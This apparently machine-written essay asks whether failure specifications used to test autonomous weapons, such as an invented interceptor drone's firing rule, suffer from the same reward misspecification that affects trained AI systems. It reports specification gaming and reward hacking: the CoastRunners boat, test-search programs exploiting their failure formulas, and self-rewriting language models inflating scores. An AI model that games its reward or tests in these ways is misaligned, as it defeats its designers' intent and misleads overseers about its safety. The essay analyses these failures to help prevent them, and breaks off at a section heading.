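# Reward misspecification and weapon failure specifications: where the comparison breaks down

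## Failure specifications, reward functions and the argument that they fail alike

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. People also use the term more loosely. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) describes the Pentagon as pushing AI into its weapons with no agreement on what the words mean.

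Before a military fields such a weapon, engineers test it, and they need a rule that defines which of its behaviours count as failures. Many engineers write this rule as a formula, called a failure specification. Researchers who train AI systems also write a formula, the reward function, which scores the system's behaviour during training and so determines what it learns.

Systems trained with reward functions regularly learn to score well by doing something nobody wanted. Failure specifications might have the same problem, because both kinds of formula stand in for human judgments that are hard to write down. Whether they do depends on how each formula works and on what people do with the systems that score well on it.

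### How engineers look for failures

The system under test may be the whole weapon or only its controller, the software that turns sensor readings into commands. Engineers used to write controllers as explicit rules. A learned controller instead gets its behaviour from training, either by trial and error or by imitating a human operator. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) points out that neither method guarantees good behaviour on edge cases. Engineers also can't tell what a large neural network will do next by inspecting it, so they usually treat the controller as a black box, running it many times in a simulator and observing the results.

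Something then has to decide whether each run passed, which software testers call the test oracle. A person watching replays could be the oracle, but here it is usually the failure specification. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define a failure as any violation of the specification. They grant that plain language or human preferences would be more expressive, but engineers tend to prefer a formal language because it is less ambiguous and a computer can evaluate it quickly. One of the survey's examples, from aviation, is that two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. A single simulated flight that breaks this rule is enough to prove a violation.

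Flights that violate the specification are hard to find because mature systems rarely fail. Falsification automates the search. A program varies conditions such as the wind, the sensor noise or the path of another aircraft, and reruns the simulation until it finds a violation or reaches its limit on simulation runs. Some methods look for the most likely path to failure rather than any failure. The best known is adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning. Engineers who also want to estimate the overall probability of failure need a model of the operating distribution, meaning the range of situations the system meets in use and how often each occurs.

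If an adequate search finds no failure, the system passes. A pass means only that the search found no violation of the formula under the conditions it covered.

### Signal temporal logic and an interceptor drone

Engineers often write these specifications in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its formulas are built from comparisons, such as "speed is below 120", using connectives (and, or, not, if–then) and temporal operators, which specify when a condition must hold. The operator G, for "globally", means "at every moment of the run". According to Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, most specifications in industry have the form "at every moment, if some trigger occurs, then some condition must hold".

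Take an invented weapon of a kind that militaries are now keen to buy, an interceptor drone that guards a base against hostile drones. (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports on a Pentagon memo meant to reform the lengthy approval process for counter-drone weapons.) The interceptor's requirement is:

G(fire → (c ≥ 0.9 and d ≥ 50))

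Here c is the classifier's confidence that the track is hostile, on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is the distance in metres from the predicted debris impact to the nearest mapped civilian object. The interceptor may fire only if the classifier is at least 90 percent confident and the debris is predicted to land at least 50 metres from any mapped civilian object.

A pass or fail result gives a falsification program little guidance, because it doesn't distinguish a run that barely passed from one that passed easily. Robustness distinguishes them by measuring how much a run satisfies the formula (a positive number) or violates it (a negative number). Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, show two runs of a controller whose output must stay at or below 1.1. One run comes close to the limit without crossing it and has a robustness of +0.048, while the other overshoots and has a robustness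 of −0.198. In compound formulas, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, "not" flips the sign, and G takes the smallest value over the whole run. The robustness of a run is therefore its margin at the worst moment, and a falsification program can look for failures by trying conditions that shrink this margin until it goes below zero.

Units get in the way. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car whose specification mentions both engine revolutions, in the thousands, and speed, in the tens; the larger quantity can mask the smaller one completely. The interceptor has the same problem, with a confidence that never exceeds 1 next to a distance in tens of metres. A usual remedy is to scale each margin first. Suppose the interceptor fires once, with c = 0.95 and d = 62:

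confidence margin: (0.95 − 0.9) / 0.1 = 0.5

distance margin: (62 − 50) / 50 = 0.24

robustness: the smaller of 0.5 and 0.24, which is 0.24

The divisors are a matter of choice. Here, 0.1 is the gap between the threshold and full confidence, and 50 is the threshold distance. Without scaling, the margins would be 0.05 and 12, and the score would be the smaller one, 0.05. The distance would then have no effect on the score until the debris came within 50.05 metres of a mapped building. Scaling doesn't change a margin's sign, so it never turns a pass into a failure, but it does change which runs look like near misses and therefore where the search goes next.

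An if–then requirement is automatically true when its "if" part is false, so one can assign a robustness of plus infinity to the moments when the interceptor holds fire. Those moments then drop out when G takes the minimum. As a result, an interceptor that never fires has a perfect score. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, and Yamaguchi and colleagues describe a variant of the logic that exposes it. When the trigger never occurs, the tool reports an infinite value instead of an ordinary margin, so an engineer can see that the run did not exercise the requirement. In practice, the engineers would add a second requirement, that hostile drones get stopped.

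The shot with a robustness of 0.24 passes. Whether it was a good shot is another matter, because the formula leaves out a good deal that the base commander would care about:

- **Unmapped houses.** The distance d runs to the nearest *mapped* civilian object. If a family put up a house last spring and the map dates from the year before, debris can land on the roof while d stands at 62.
- **Whether the shot was needed.** The intruder may have lost its radio link and already be falling into an empty field. Nothing in the formula depends on what would have happened if the interceptor had held fire.
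- **Whether the expected harm was excessive.** A full clinic 62 metres from the debris and an empty shed 62 metres from it give the same number, although the law of armed conflict requires an attacker to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage.

Each of these is an omitted case, a situation that matters to the designers but that the formula leaves out. The quantities in the formula are also not quite the ones people care about. The commander wants to know whether the track is hostile, but c is only the classifier's confidence that it is, so a track wrongly classified as hostile with 97 percent confidence still passes.

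### Reward functions and specification gaming

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, the reward function scores the results, and the training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The designers tell the system what they want only through the score.

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish three kinds of specification, using the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, which is for the mug to reach its new place within a reasonable time with nothing broken. The design specification is the formula the designer writes, which might, for example, reward the robot for keeping clear of other objects and penalize it for slowness or a wrong location. The revealed specification is what the robot ends up doing. Reward misspecification is a gap between the first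 two, where what the reward function scores highly differs from what its designers want. According to Rudner and Toner, the more complex the task, the harder it is to find a formula that comes close enough to the ideal specification.

The classic illustration comes from 2016, when researchers at OpenAI trained a system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, using the game's own score as the reward. They assumed that the score would reflect progress around the course, but the game also gives points for hitting targets along the way, and the targets reappear after a while. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such episodes, reproduces the researchers' account. The boat found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets again and again, timed to their return. Despite catching fire, ramming other boats and going the wrong way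 along the track, it scored about 20 percent more than human players on average, and more than it could have earned by finishing the race normally.

This is specification gaming, in which optimising against a specification produces behaviour that satisfies its letter but defeats its purpose. The learning algorithm worked as it should have. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, stress that the fault in such cases lies in the task specification, and that better algorithms can make the gaming worse. A weak learner may never find the lagoon and may race more or less as intended, while a strong one finds it. The difference is optimisation pressure, the degree to which a process searches for and keeps whatever scores well on a formula. The problem persists in newer systems, and Dharna and colleagues argue that large models trained on internet-scale data can greatly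 worsen it.

They draw a second lesson from the boat that deserves more attention. A gap in a formula does damage only if the environment makes it exploitable and something searches hard enough to find the exploit. With a slightly different layout of targets, or no lagoon, the same reward function probably wouldn't have led the boat to circle endlessly, so no one could have predicted the failure from the reward function alone.

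*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking using two reward functions, a true one that captures what the designers want and a proxy that they wrote down. The definition also needs a set of possible policies, where a policy is a complete way of behaving. The pair of reward functions is hackable if moving from one policy in the set to another can raise the proxy score while lowering the true score. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and a move within the set that raises the proxy score never lowers the true score.

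Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. No choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner, so the pair is unhackable. Now suppose the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 but is worth 2, so the proxy reverses the owner's ranking. When the counted rooms are all worth the same, an omission is harmless as long as the omitted rooms are together worth no more than any single room the proxy still counts.

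The same check works on the interceptor. Suppose policy A takes the shot already described, which has a robustness of 0.24 and drops debris on an unmapped house. Policy B fires at c = 0.92 and d = 55, and its debris falls on open ground. B's margins are 0.2 and 0.1, so its robustness is 0.1. A process that selected interceptors by robustness would choose A, although any commander who knew the facts would prefer B.

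Skalse and colleagues also prove that when the set includes every stochastic policy, a non-constant proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies in the same order as the true reward. This result depends on rewards adding up over a run, whereas robustness takes the worst moment, so the proof does not simply carry over to temporal-logic formulas. Their definition of hackability is also deliberately strict, since a proxy counts as hackable if any bad reversal exists, even one that a given search would not reach. For a finite set of policies, they show that useful unhackable pairs always exist, and they leave open when a hackable proxy might still be safe under limited optimisation.

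### The argument from likeness

The case for expecting the same failures from both kinds of formula has four premises:

1. Each formula stands in for a judgment that nobody can write down in full.
2. Each formula has omitted cases.
3. The system's own optimisation pushes it toward those cases.
4. The formula alone decides which behaviour survives.

The conclusion is that a good score is weak evidence of acceptable conduct, and that it becomes weaker the harder the optimisation.

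With only the first two premises in place, a passing score is incomplete evidence. Suppose that one in a hundred of the shots that satisfy the interceptor's formula drops debris on an unmapped house. An engineer who knew that figure could allow for it, but the figure can change when a training process adjusts the interceptor to raise its robustness. In the engagement above, the distance margin is the smaller one, so every extra metre between 62 and 75 improves the score (at 75 metres the distance margin reaches 0.5, and beyond that the confidence margin sets the score). The easiest place to get far from mapped buildings is a part of the map with no buildings on it, and some of those parts are blank only because nobody has surveyed them lately. The share of bad shots among the good scores can therefore climb well above one in a hundred while the score improves. The adjusted interceptor will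 reach the base if the score alone decides, but not if a person checks where the debris fell.

The conclusion's last claim, that harder optimisation weakens a score, has some support, but the evidence is mixed and comes from reward functions. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. They also cite work by Pan and colleagues, who built flawed proxies by hand for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five but not in the other four.

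The first premise should stand for weapons. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) wrote *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government. The paper contrasts the physical measurements of early development, such as speed or response time, with operational testing, where the military has to decide whether a system is effective and suitable. It calls those decisions "inherently qualitative judgments". Some single properties of a weapon's conduct do reduce to numbers, and the aircraft separation rule shows that a narrow property can be written almost completely as a formula. But the judgment behind the interceptor's formula is whether a shot was acceptable, all things considered, and two thresholds don't capture everything that goes into it.

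The second premise also holds. Sparrow and colleagues argue that a complex autonomous system has so many combinations of sensor inputs, memory contents, missions and possible actions that nobody can test even a representative sample. Statistical sampling does not solve this problem, because the relevant distributions are likely to be unknown, even when no enemy is involved. Their subject is test coverage, but the point also applies to the formula. If nobody can list the situations a weapon will meet, nobody can check that the formula gives the right verdict in each of them.

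They make an exception for simple systems such as anti-lock brakes, which act when one easily understood sensor reading crosses a threshold and pose no new problem for testers. But a simpler controller would not fix the interceptor's formula, because the unmapped house is there whether the drone runs on a neural network or on ten lines of code. Engineers can patch the formula by updating the map and adding a term for whether the shot was needed. Somebody then has to define "needed" in terms of signals that the drone or the simulator can measure, and that definition will be another stand-in with gaps of its own.

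This premise alone does not establish much. Any written test is an incomplete stand-in for what it is meant to measure, including a driving test, but people don't conclude that a driving licence is worthless. The comparison with reward functions depends on the other two premises, and both are disputed.

Two of the argument's claims fit the boat better than they fit a weapon. The boat's own optimisation pushed it toward the omitted cases, because training changed its behaviour to raise the score. A falsification program changes the wind and the intruder's flight path to *lower* the score, and leaves the interceptor's behaviour as it was. The formula alone also decided which of the boat's behaviours survived training, whereas a weapon normally also faces field trials, officers who can reject it, and a legal review, in which a state examines whether it could use a new weapon lawfully. But engineers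 who keep adjusting a weapon until it passes are running a slow kind of optimisation themselves, and a team that trains a learned controller on the failure specification has turned the test formula into a reward function.

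## A formula that tests a weapon and a formula that trains one

The argument from likeness assumes that a weapon's own optimisation pushes it toward the cases its formula leaves out. For a finished controller that engineers only test, this is false. The controller comes out of the test with the same code and the same parameters it had going in, however many gaps the failure specification has. (The exception would be a controller with a planner that searches, during flight, for whichever action scores best on the specification.)

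Testing involves optimisation that exploits flaws in the formula, but it optimises the test conditions. The flaws therefore lead to misleading test results, not to a weapon that has learned to drop debris on houses.

### Where the verdict goes

Software testers call the difficulty of judging test results the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys the research on it. The survey found that researchers had worked for nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically but had paid much less attention to judging the results automatically. Where no formula is adequate, the last resort is a person, who may know about norms and expectations that nobody has written down.

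They define a test oracle as a function that takes a record of what the testers did to the system and what they observed, and returns "acceptable" or "not acceptable" (or, for some records, nothing). They imagine a perfect oracle, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer and which nobody has except in trivial cases. A real oracle is sound if everything it accepts is acceptable by the ground truth. It is complete if it accepts everything the ground truth accepts, and in general no oracle is both sound and complete.

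The interceptor's formula is unsound because it accepts a shot that drops debris on an unmapped house, an error called a false pass here. It is also incomplete because it can reject a harmless shot, which is a false alarm. If a barn burned down last winter and the map still shows it, the formula rejects a harmless shot whose debris lands 45 metres from the empty plot. Barr and colleagues remark that specifications, where they exist at all, quickly fall out of date, and an old map produces both errors.

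This definition is used to judge a record, and the verdict goes to people rather than back into the system. In aviation, for example, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (*Adaptive Stress Testing*, 2018) searched for near-collisions in prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. They had the system only as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so their search could not change it. They reported their findings to the development team, and someone on that team had to read them and decide what to do before ACAS X could be changed.

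A reward, by contrast, updates the policy directly, often many thousands of times, without anybody reading it. Training treats a false pass as a success, so it makes the behaviour that produced the pass more frequent.

### The same gap at 2 percent and at 6 percent

Suppose the interceptor fires one shot per engagement and controls when it fires as the intruder crosses the area. The timing determines where the debris falls. In 20 percent of engagements, it fires over unmapped ground. Some of that ground has people on it, so 10 percent of those shots harm someone. Shots over mapped ground harm nobody. In 1,000 engagements, it fires 200 shots over unmapped ground and 20 of them harm someone, so 2 percent of all engagements cause harm.

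An unsound oracle passes all 20 engagements in which the interceptor fires over unmapped ground. This is a serious defect in the test, but it doesn't change how often the interceptor fires there. If the engineers run the same formula over another 10,000 simulated engagements and the intruders keep coming by the same routes, the interceptor will still fire over unmapped ground a fifth of the time.

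Suppose a team trains the interceptor instead, with a reward of 1 for each interception in which the shot satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. Over mapped ground, the interceptor has to wait for a gap between buildings, and it hits 80 percent of the time. Over unmapped ground, the distance condition rarely delays it, so it fires sooner and hits 95 percent of the time.

Take a very crude training rule, under which each new version of the interceptor copies the successful engagements of the last one in proportion to how often they occurred. Out of 100 engagements, 20 are over unmapped ground and 19 of those succeed. The other 80 are over mapped ground and 64 succeed. That makes 83 successes, of which 19 were over unmapped ground, so the next version fires there 23 percent of the time. Each round multiplies the odds of firing over unmapped ground by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19:

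| Rounds of training | Shots over unmapped ground | Successful interceptions | Engagements that harm someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 83% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 37% | 86% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 58% | 89% | 5.8% |
| 20 | 89% | 93% | 8.9% |

The share passes 60 percent in the eleventh round. At exactly 60 percent, the harm rate is 6 percent, up from 2 percent before training, and the success rate has risen from 83 to 89 percent. A team that watched only the score would see steady improvement. The additional 4 percentage points of harm came from training on a formula with a hole in it.

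The omission alone would not have increased the harm. If the drone hit 80 percent of the time over both mapped and unmapped ground, the copying rule would leave the unmapped share at 20 percent and the harm at 2 percent. If it hit only 70 percent of the time over unmapped ground, perhaps because there were fewer landmarks to navigate by, ten rounds would cut the share to about 6 percent and the harm to 0.6 percent, and training would have made the weapon safer by accident. Training makes an omitted harm worse when the harmful behaviour also scores better, as it did for the racing boat, which scored more by circling in the lagoon than by finishing the race.

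### What the search program optimises

Adaptive stress testing is a good place to see optimisation at work inside a test, because it has an explicit reward function of its own. It is also still current: *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) sets it out for maritime systems. Lee and colleagues state the problem as follows:

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ₋₁ | sₙ₋₁)

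subject to sₙ being in E

Here sₜ is the state of the simulation at step t, and xₜ is the disturbance that the search program chooses at that step, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a turn by the intruder. p(xₜ | sₜ) is the probability of that disturbance in that state, and E is the set of failure states. For the interceptor, E contains every state in which the drone fires with c below 0.9 or d below 50. The program looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in E. It cannot vary the controller's parameters.

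The reward function turns this into a task for reinforcement learning. It has one line for each situation the program can be in:

- **The run ends in a failure.** The program receives a constant R, which is zero or more.
- **The run ends without a failure.** The program receives −m, where m is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failing. The user defines it. For the interceptor it could be the run's robustness.
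- **The run is still going.** The program receives log p(x | s), the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it has just chosen. This is zero for a certain event and increasingly negative for rarer ones.

The formula uses logarithms because reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, while the probability of a whole sequence is a product. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose one path to failure needs three disturbances with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The product is 0.02 and the logarithms add up to −3.9. Another path needs disturbances with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives 0.002 and −6.2. The first path has the higher total and is ten times as likely, so the program chooses it. R is the same for slight and severe failures, so once the program has found one, it searches only for a more probable failure,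 not a worse one.

This reward function can itself favor the wrong run. Suppose a run without a failure has three disturbances of probability 0.5 each, whose logarithms add up to −2.1. If R is 0 and the run misses failure by a distance of 1, its total is −3.1, which is higher than the most likely failure's total of −3.9. The program would then settle on the run without a failure. Lee and colleagues therefore require a sufficiently large difference between R and −m. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gets the same effect with a large fixed penalty for every run that ends without a failure.

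The probability terms already guard against one kind of useless result. Lee and colleagues note that in many domains "failures can almost always be reached", for instance when an oncoming car swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid that collision, but a program rewarded only for finding failures could still return it. Weighting by probability favours more ordinary events. This requires a good model of which disturbances are ordinary, and it misleads when an enemy chooses the disturbances.

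### Collisions that were not the car's fault

Weighting by probability is not enough. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) simulated a car approaching a crosswalk while one pedestrian tried to cross. The car followed a standard driving model and was supposed to brake for the pedestrian. The search program controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. If a run ended without a failure, the program lost 10,000 points, plus 1,000 times the distance between the car and the pedestrian. At each step, it also lost more points the further its choice was from typical behaviour.

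The trained search program generated 1,000 action sequences, and those that ended in a collision were kept. Most of the failures were not the car's fault. In one, the car slows as the pedestrian approaches and stays in its lane, and the pedestrian walks into its side as it passes.

A second experiment, with two cars and two pedestrians, gave an even more lopsided result. The 25 failures the program had to return were all variations on one event. The lead car stops well short of the crosswalk. A pedestrian then walks up to the stationary car until they are less than half a metre apart, which the formula counts as a failure of the car.

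This is specification gaming by the search program, whose reward depends on the failure formula. So the lesson of the boat race carries over to testing, but it applies to the tester's own software.

The search exploits false alarms, in which the formula rejects conduct that any sensible person would accept, such as a car staying stopped with a pedestrian pressed up against it. Training on the interceptor's formula exploited false passes, which bring a search program no reward. When the interceptor drops debris on an unmapped house, the run ends without a violation and the program receives the miss-distance penalty. Unmapped ground tends to give wide distance margins, and therefore large penalties, so the search will usually steer away from it. More searching with the same formula will not reveal the failure at that house.

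### Adding fault to the formula

Corso and colleagues then counted a collision as a failure only if the car had behaved improperly for more than a set fraction of the run. They judged its behavior by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of mathematical driving rules that specifies a minimum safe distance and a proper response once a situation has become dangerous. A program can use these rules to label the car's behavior at each time step as proper or improper. In every failure the new search found, the car had behaved improperly at some point, and in most of them it had done so for more than 25 percent of the time steps. One of these runs would be useful to an engineer because it shows sensor noise leading the car to keep driving when the pedestrian walks out in front of it.

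Some of the improvement is to be expected, because the search was rewarded for finding improper conduct under the same rules that graded its results. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) provides better evidence because its reward and its grade came from different sources. People labelled simulated highway situations as dangerous or not, a neural network learned to predict the labels, and its predictions guided the search. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety was used only to grade the results. In one of two starting configurations, the median share of improper conduct in the failures was 32 percent, compared with 21 percent for a search that used only the distance to the car ahead. The gain was modest, and it came from using human judgment to guide the search.

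Later work suggests that the problem in Corso and colleagues' small 2019 crosswalk example is common. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) checked the collisions that several programs generated for a self-driving system in urban traffic. They reran each encounter with the other vehicle's movements unchanged and a model of a careful and competent driver in place of the tested system. If the model driver avoided the crash, they blamed the tested system. By this standard, the system was to blame for 7.3 percent of the collisions generated by STRIVE, 21.1 percent of those from a simple rule-based method and 44.8 percent of those from SafeSim. It was to blame for 88.7 percent of those from their own generator, which they designed to produce collisions that were the system's fault.

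So engineers could learn little about the system they were testing from more than nine in ten of STRIVE's collisions. Many were also physically doubtful. On average, the attacking vehicle exceeded the limits on plausible acceleration or jerk in 36 percent of the time steps. But the exact shares depend on the standard of care. With two other models of a good driver, Xiao and colleagues' own figure was 79.7 and 97.1 percent, and on roundabouts, by the original standard, it fell to 57.5 percent.

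Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, call the behaviour of such search programs "reward-hacking". They screen the failures with formulas in signal temporal logic, the language of the interceptor's requirement. The formulas exclude a collision if the other car cut in or braked at an unsafe distance, or accelerated into the tested car from behind. The search program earns its bonus only for the collisions that remain. In their comparison, a learning program rewarded for every collision found fewer valid failures than a simpler program that fixed the other car's moves before the run. When the learning program was rewarded only for valid failures, it found more of them than the simpler one. Adding a search over starting positions and speeds then increased the number of valid failures by a further 60 to 70 percent.

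Testers can also restrict the adversary directly. *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents* (Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a chase on a grid, in which the tested player must keep a minimum distance from a pursuer for a certain number of steps. A pursuer that can jump to the tested player's square wins every time, so testers learn nothing about that player. The paper adds a second formula that limits the pursuer to one square per step in each direction. For the interceptor, the equivalent would be a rule that intruders may not turn more sharply than a real drone can.

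Each of these repairs adds a formula that stands in for another judgment, about fault or plausibility. Road traffic has written standards to borrow from, and Xiao and colleagues took their idea of a careful driver from a United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping. For the interceptor, somebody would have to write down what a careful and competent operator does when a hostile drone is 50 seconds from the fuel store and the only clear shot is over a village. That judgment is close to the one the failure specification could not capture.

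### What a gamed search costs

The least serious consequence is wasted work. Somebody has to look at 25 recordings of a pedestrian walking up to a parked car and conclude that the car is fine. To reduce this work, Humeniuk and colleagues used software to group roughly 200 distinct failures for each controller into about 12 patterns, so that an engineer can look at one example of each pattern.

Missed failures are more serious. In the experiment with two cars and two pedestrians, Corso and colleagues repeated the search with a bonus for failures that differed from those already found. With the same number of iterations, the program again returned 25 failures: 15 caused by a pedestrian, 4 by the lead car not braking hard enough, and 6 by the second car following too closely. The last ten were real weaknesses that the original search had missed because it used all its iterations on the stationary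 car. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) describes a general tendency of falsification methods to settle on one way of failing and leave the others unexplored.

Newer search programs find failures faster, but this helps only partly. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) used a language model as the search program in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*. The model receives the formula, the names of the inputs it can vary and the results of recent runs, then proposes the next conditions to simulate. One requirement in their benchmark is that a car's speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. A conventional search program starts with ten unlabeled numbers to vary. The language model uses the labels "throttle" and "brake" on those numbers to set the throttle to full and the brake to zero, which violates the requirement on the first run.

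The language model did best or tied for best on 14 of 21 requirements, judged first by how reliably it found a violation and then by how few simulations it needed. On six, it found a violation in the first simulation in all ten attempts. On four others it never found one, although FReaK, a competing tool, found violations of all four in every one of its ten attempts. The language model's smaller budget of 100 simulations, against FReaK's 1,500, probably doesn't explain this, because FReaK needed only 2 to 45 simulations on average for those four. Two of the four were difficult because they concern the car's gear, which changes in whole steps. The robustness score therefore stayed at a fixed level, and the model couldn't tell whether it was getting closer to a violation. The main experiments used GPT-5 mini, a small model by current standards, and the more capable models in the comparison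 generally did better.

A team that had relied on the language model alone would have four clean results for systems that another tool can break within an afternoon. Such false assurance is the most dangerous result of a poor search, because people are tempted to read a clean result as proof of safety.

A high failure count is not much easier to interpret. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that a team of cooperating test programs raised the number of failures from 12 to 52 per 100 highway scenarios. Xiao and colleagues' results raise the question, for any such count, of how many failures a competent driver would have avoided. A count of failures found by adversarial search also does not give the failure rate to expect in service. Corso and colleagues treat estimating that rate as a separate task in their survey.

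All of these problems affect what the engineers know about the weapon. A search program that has learned to send simulated pedestrians into parked cars does not affect real pedestrians, and nobody installs it in a vehicle after the test. A controller does go into service, so if it has learned to game its reward, it repeats the behaviour in every engagement where it can. In the interceptor example, this adds 40 harmful shots per 1,000.

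### When the missed failure kills anyway

A critic can fairly reply that this difference doesn't matter to people hit by debris. A weapon that harms people in 2 percent of engagements because its testers missed the problem does as much damage per shot as one that reached 2 percent through bad training. The tested weapon may even be worse. If the interceptor had fired over unmapped ground in 70 percent of engagements from the start, its harm rate would have been 7 percent without any training, compared with 6 percent for the trained version.

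This is right about the harm, which is a reason to take gaps in a test formula seriously. The gap also contributed to the outcome, since an officer might have rejected the weapon after a better test, and then the rate would have been zero. Live trials won't necessarily catch what the formula missed. If the true rate is 2 percent, the chance that 50 trial shots harm nobody is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent. Testers also know about any new house on a trial range, which isn't true in most other places.

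The two failures still have different causes, so they need different remedies. If the formula was only used to test the weapon, the testers lacked information. Someone can survey the ground, correct the map and run the old recordings through the new formula. Those recordings are still good evidence because the controller that produced them is still in service. They will show which shots were bad and roughly how often such shots occur. The commander can then forbid firing over that ground, or the engineers can change the controller.

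A weapon trained on the formula needs more than a better map. The team will see from the old recordings that something went wrong, but to fix it they have to retrain with a corrected reward, which produces a new controller whose behaviour nobody has recorded yet. That controller may exploit something else the formula leaves out, perhaps by shooting down drones that were already falling. The team therefore has to examine it from scratch, using checks that were not part of its reward.

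The tested weapon keeps its advantage only while its controller is unchanged. Once engineers change the controller in response to a failed test and run the same formula again, the old recordings no longer show how the weapon behaves, and the test results have begun to influence the behavior of the next version.

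## How a test formula can come to shape the weapon

A test formula can influence a weapon's next version in four ways. A team can fix the weapon and retest it against the same formula. It can make several versions of the weapon's software and keep the one that scores best on the formula. It can train the controller on the failures that a falsification program finds, or have a program generate the controller directly from the formula. The formula's influence grows roughly in that order, because the later methods compare more behaviours on the formula and people look at fewer of them.

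### Goodhart's law

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical patterns tend to break down once people put pressure on them "for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish a goal, which somebody wants, from a proxy, which stands in for it. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between the two. They divide these effects into four variants by cause.

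The regressional variant needs only random error. If the proxy equals the goal plus noise, selecting for a high proxy value also tends to select for a large error, so the result is usually worse than the proxy suggested. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

In the extremal variant, very high scores occur in unusual conditions where the score no longer tracks what it was meant to measure. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. For the interceptor, a point 60 metres from the nearest mapped building is usually 60 metres from people, but a point 3 kilometres from the nearest mapped building may just be in an area nobody has mapped.

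In the causal variant, someone changes the proxy without advancing the goal, like a teacher who raises the grades of pupils who have learned nothing more. An engineer could do this to the interceptor by rescaling its classifier to report 0.95 where it used to report 0.85. More shots would then satisfy the formula, even though the number of hostile tracks would be the same.

The adversarial variant involves a second party with aims of its own, such as a contractor whose payment depends on a pass.

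### Fixing and retesting

When a team fixes a weapon and retests it, the engineers do the optimising. Suppose a simulated run shows debris landing 45 metres from a mapped clinic. An engineer makes the drone hold fire until the predicted impact point is clear of mapped buildings, and the test no longer records a violation. Some of the delayed shots now happen over unmapped ground. If that adds 5 engagements in every 100 to the 20 that already ended there, the share of engagements that cause harm rises from 2 to 2.5 percent while the test result improves.

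This process can change the weapon only to a limited extent. Each round takes work, so a team may manage only a few dozen. A person who watches the recordings can notice that the drone has started firing over blank parts of the map. The engineer presumably also wants the weapon to work, and can reject a fix that merely satisfies the formula.

Reusing the same test scenarios can also make changes look like improvements when they are not. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this problem in small language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of test questions. Hu and Tang also scored rewrites on 600 other questions. After the first round, only 4 to 39 percent of those rewrites were real improvements, depending on the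 setting.

The recorded score could only go up, because the program discarded every change that didn't raise it. By the end, the recorded score exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the test set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. A weapon team that reruns the same 16 awkward intercepts after every fix follows much the same procedure, though it would probably see less inflation because engineers choose their changes better than a small language model does.

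*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), an Institute for Defense Analyses guide for military testers, warns of a related problem. A system over-optimised for one task may be hard to upgrade or to transfer to a similar task. Porter and colleagues want testers to find out how far a programme has sacrificed this flexibility to do better at one task.

### Choosing the best of 20 builds

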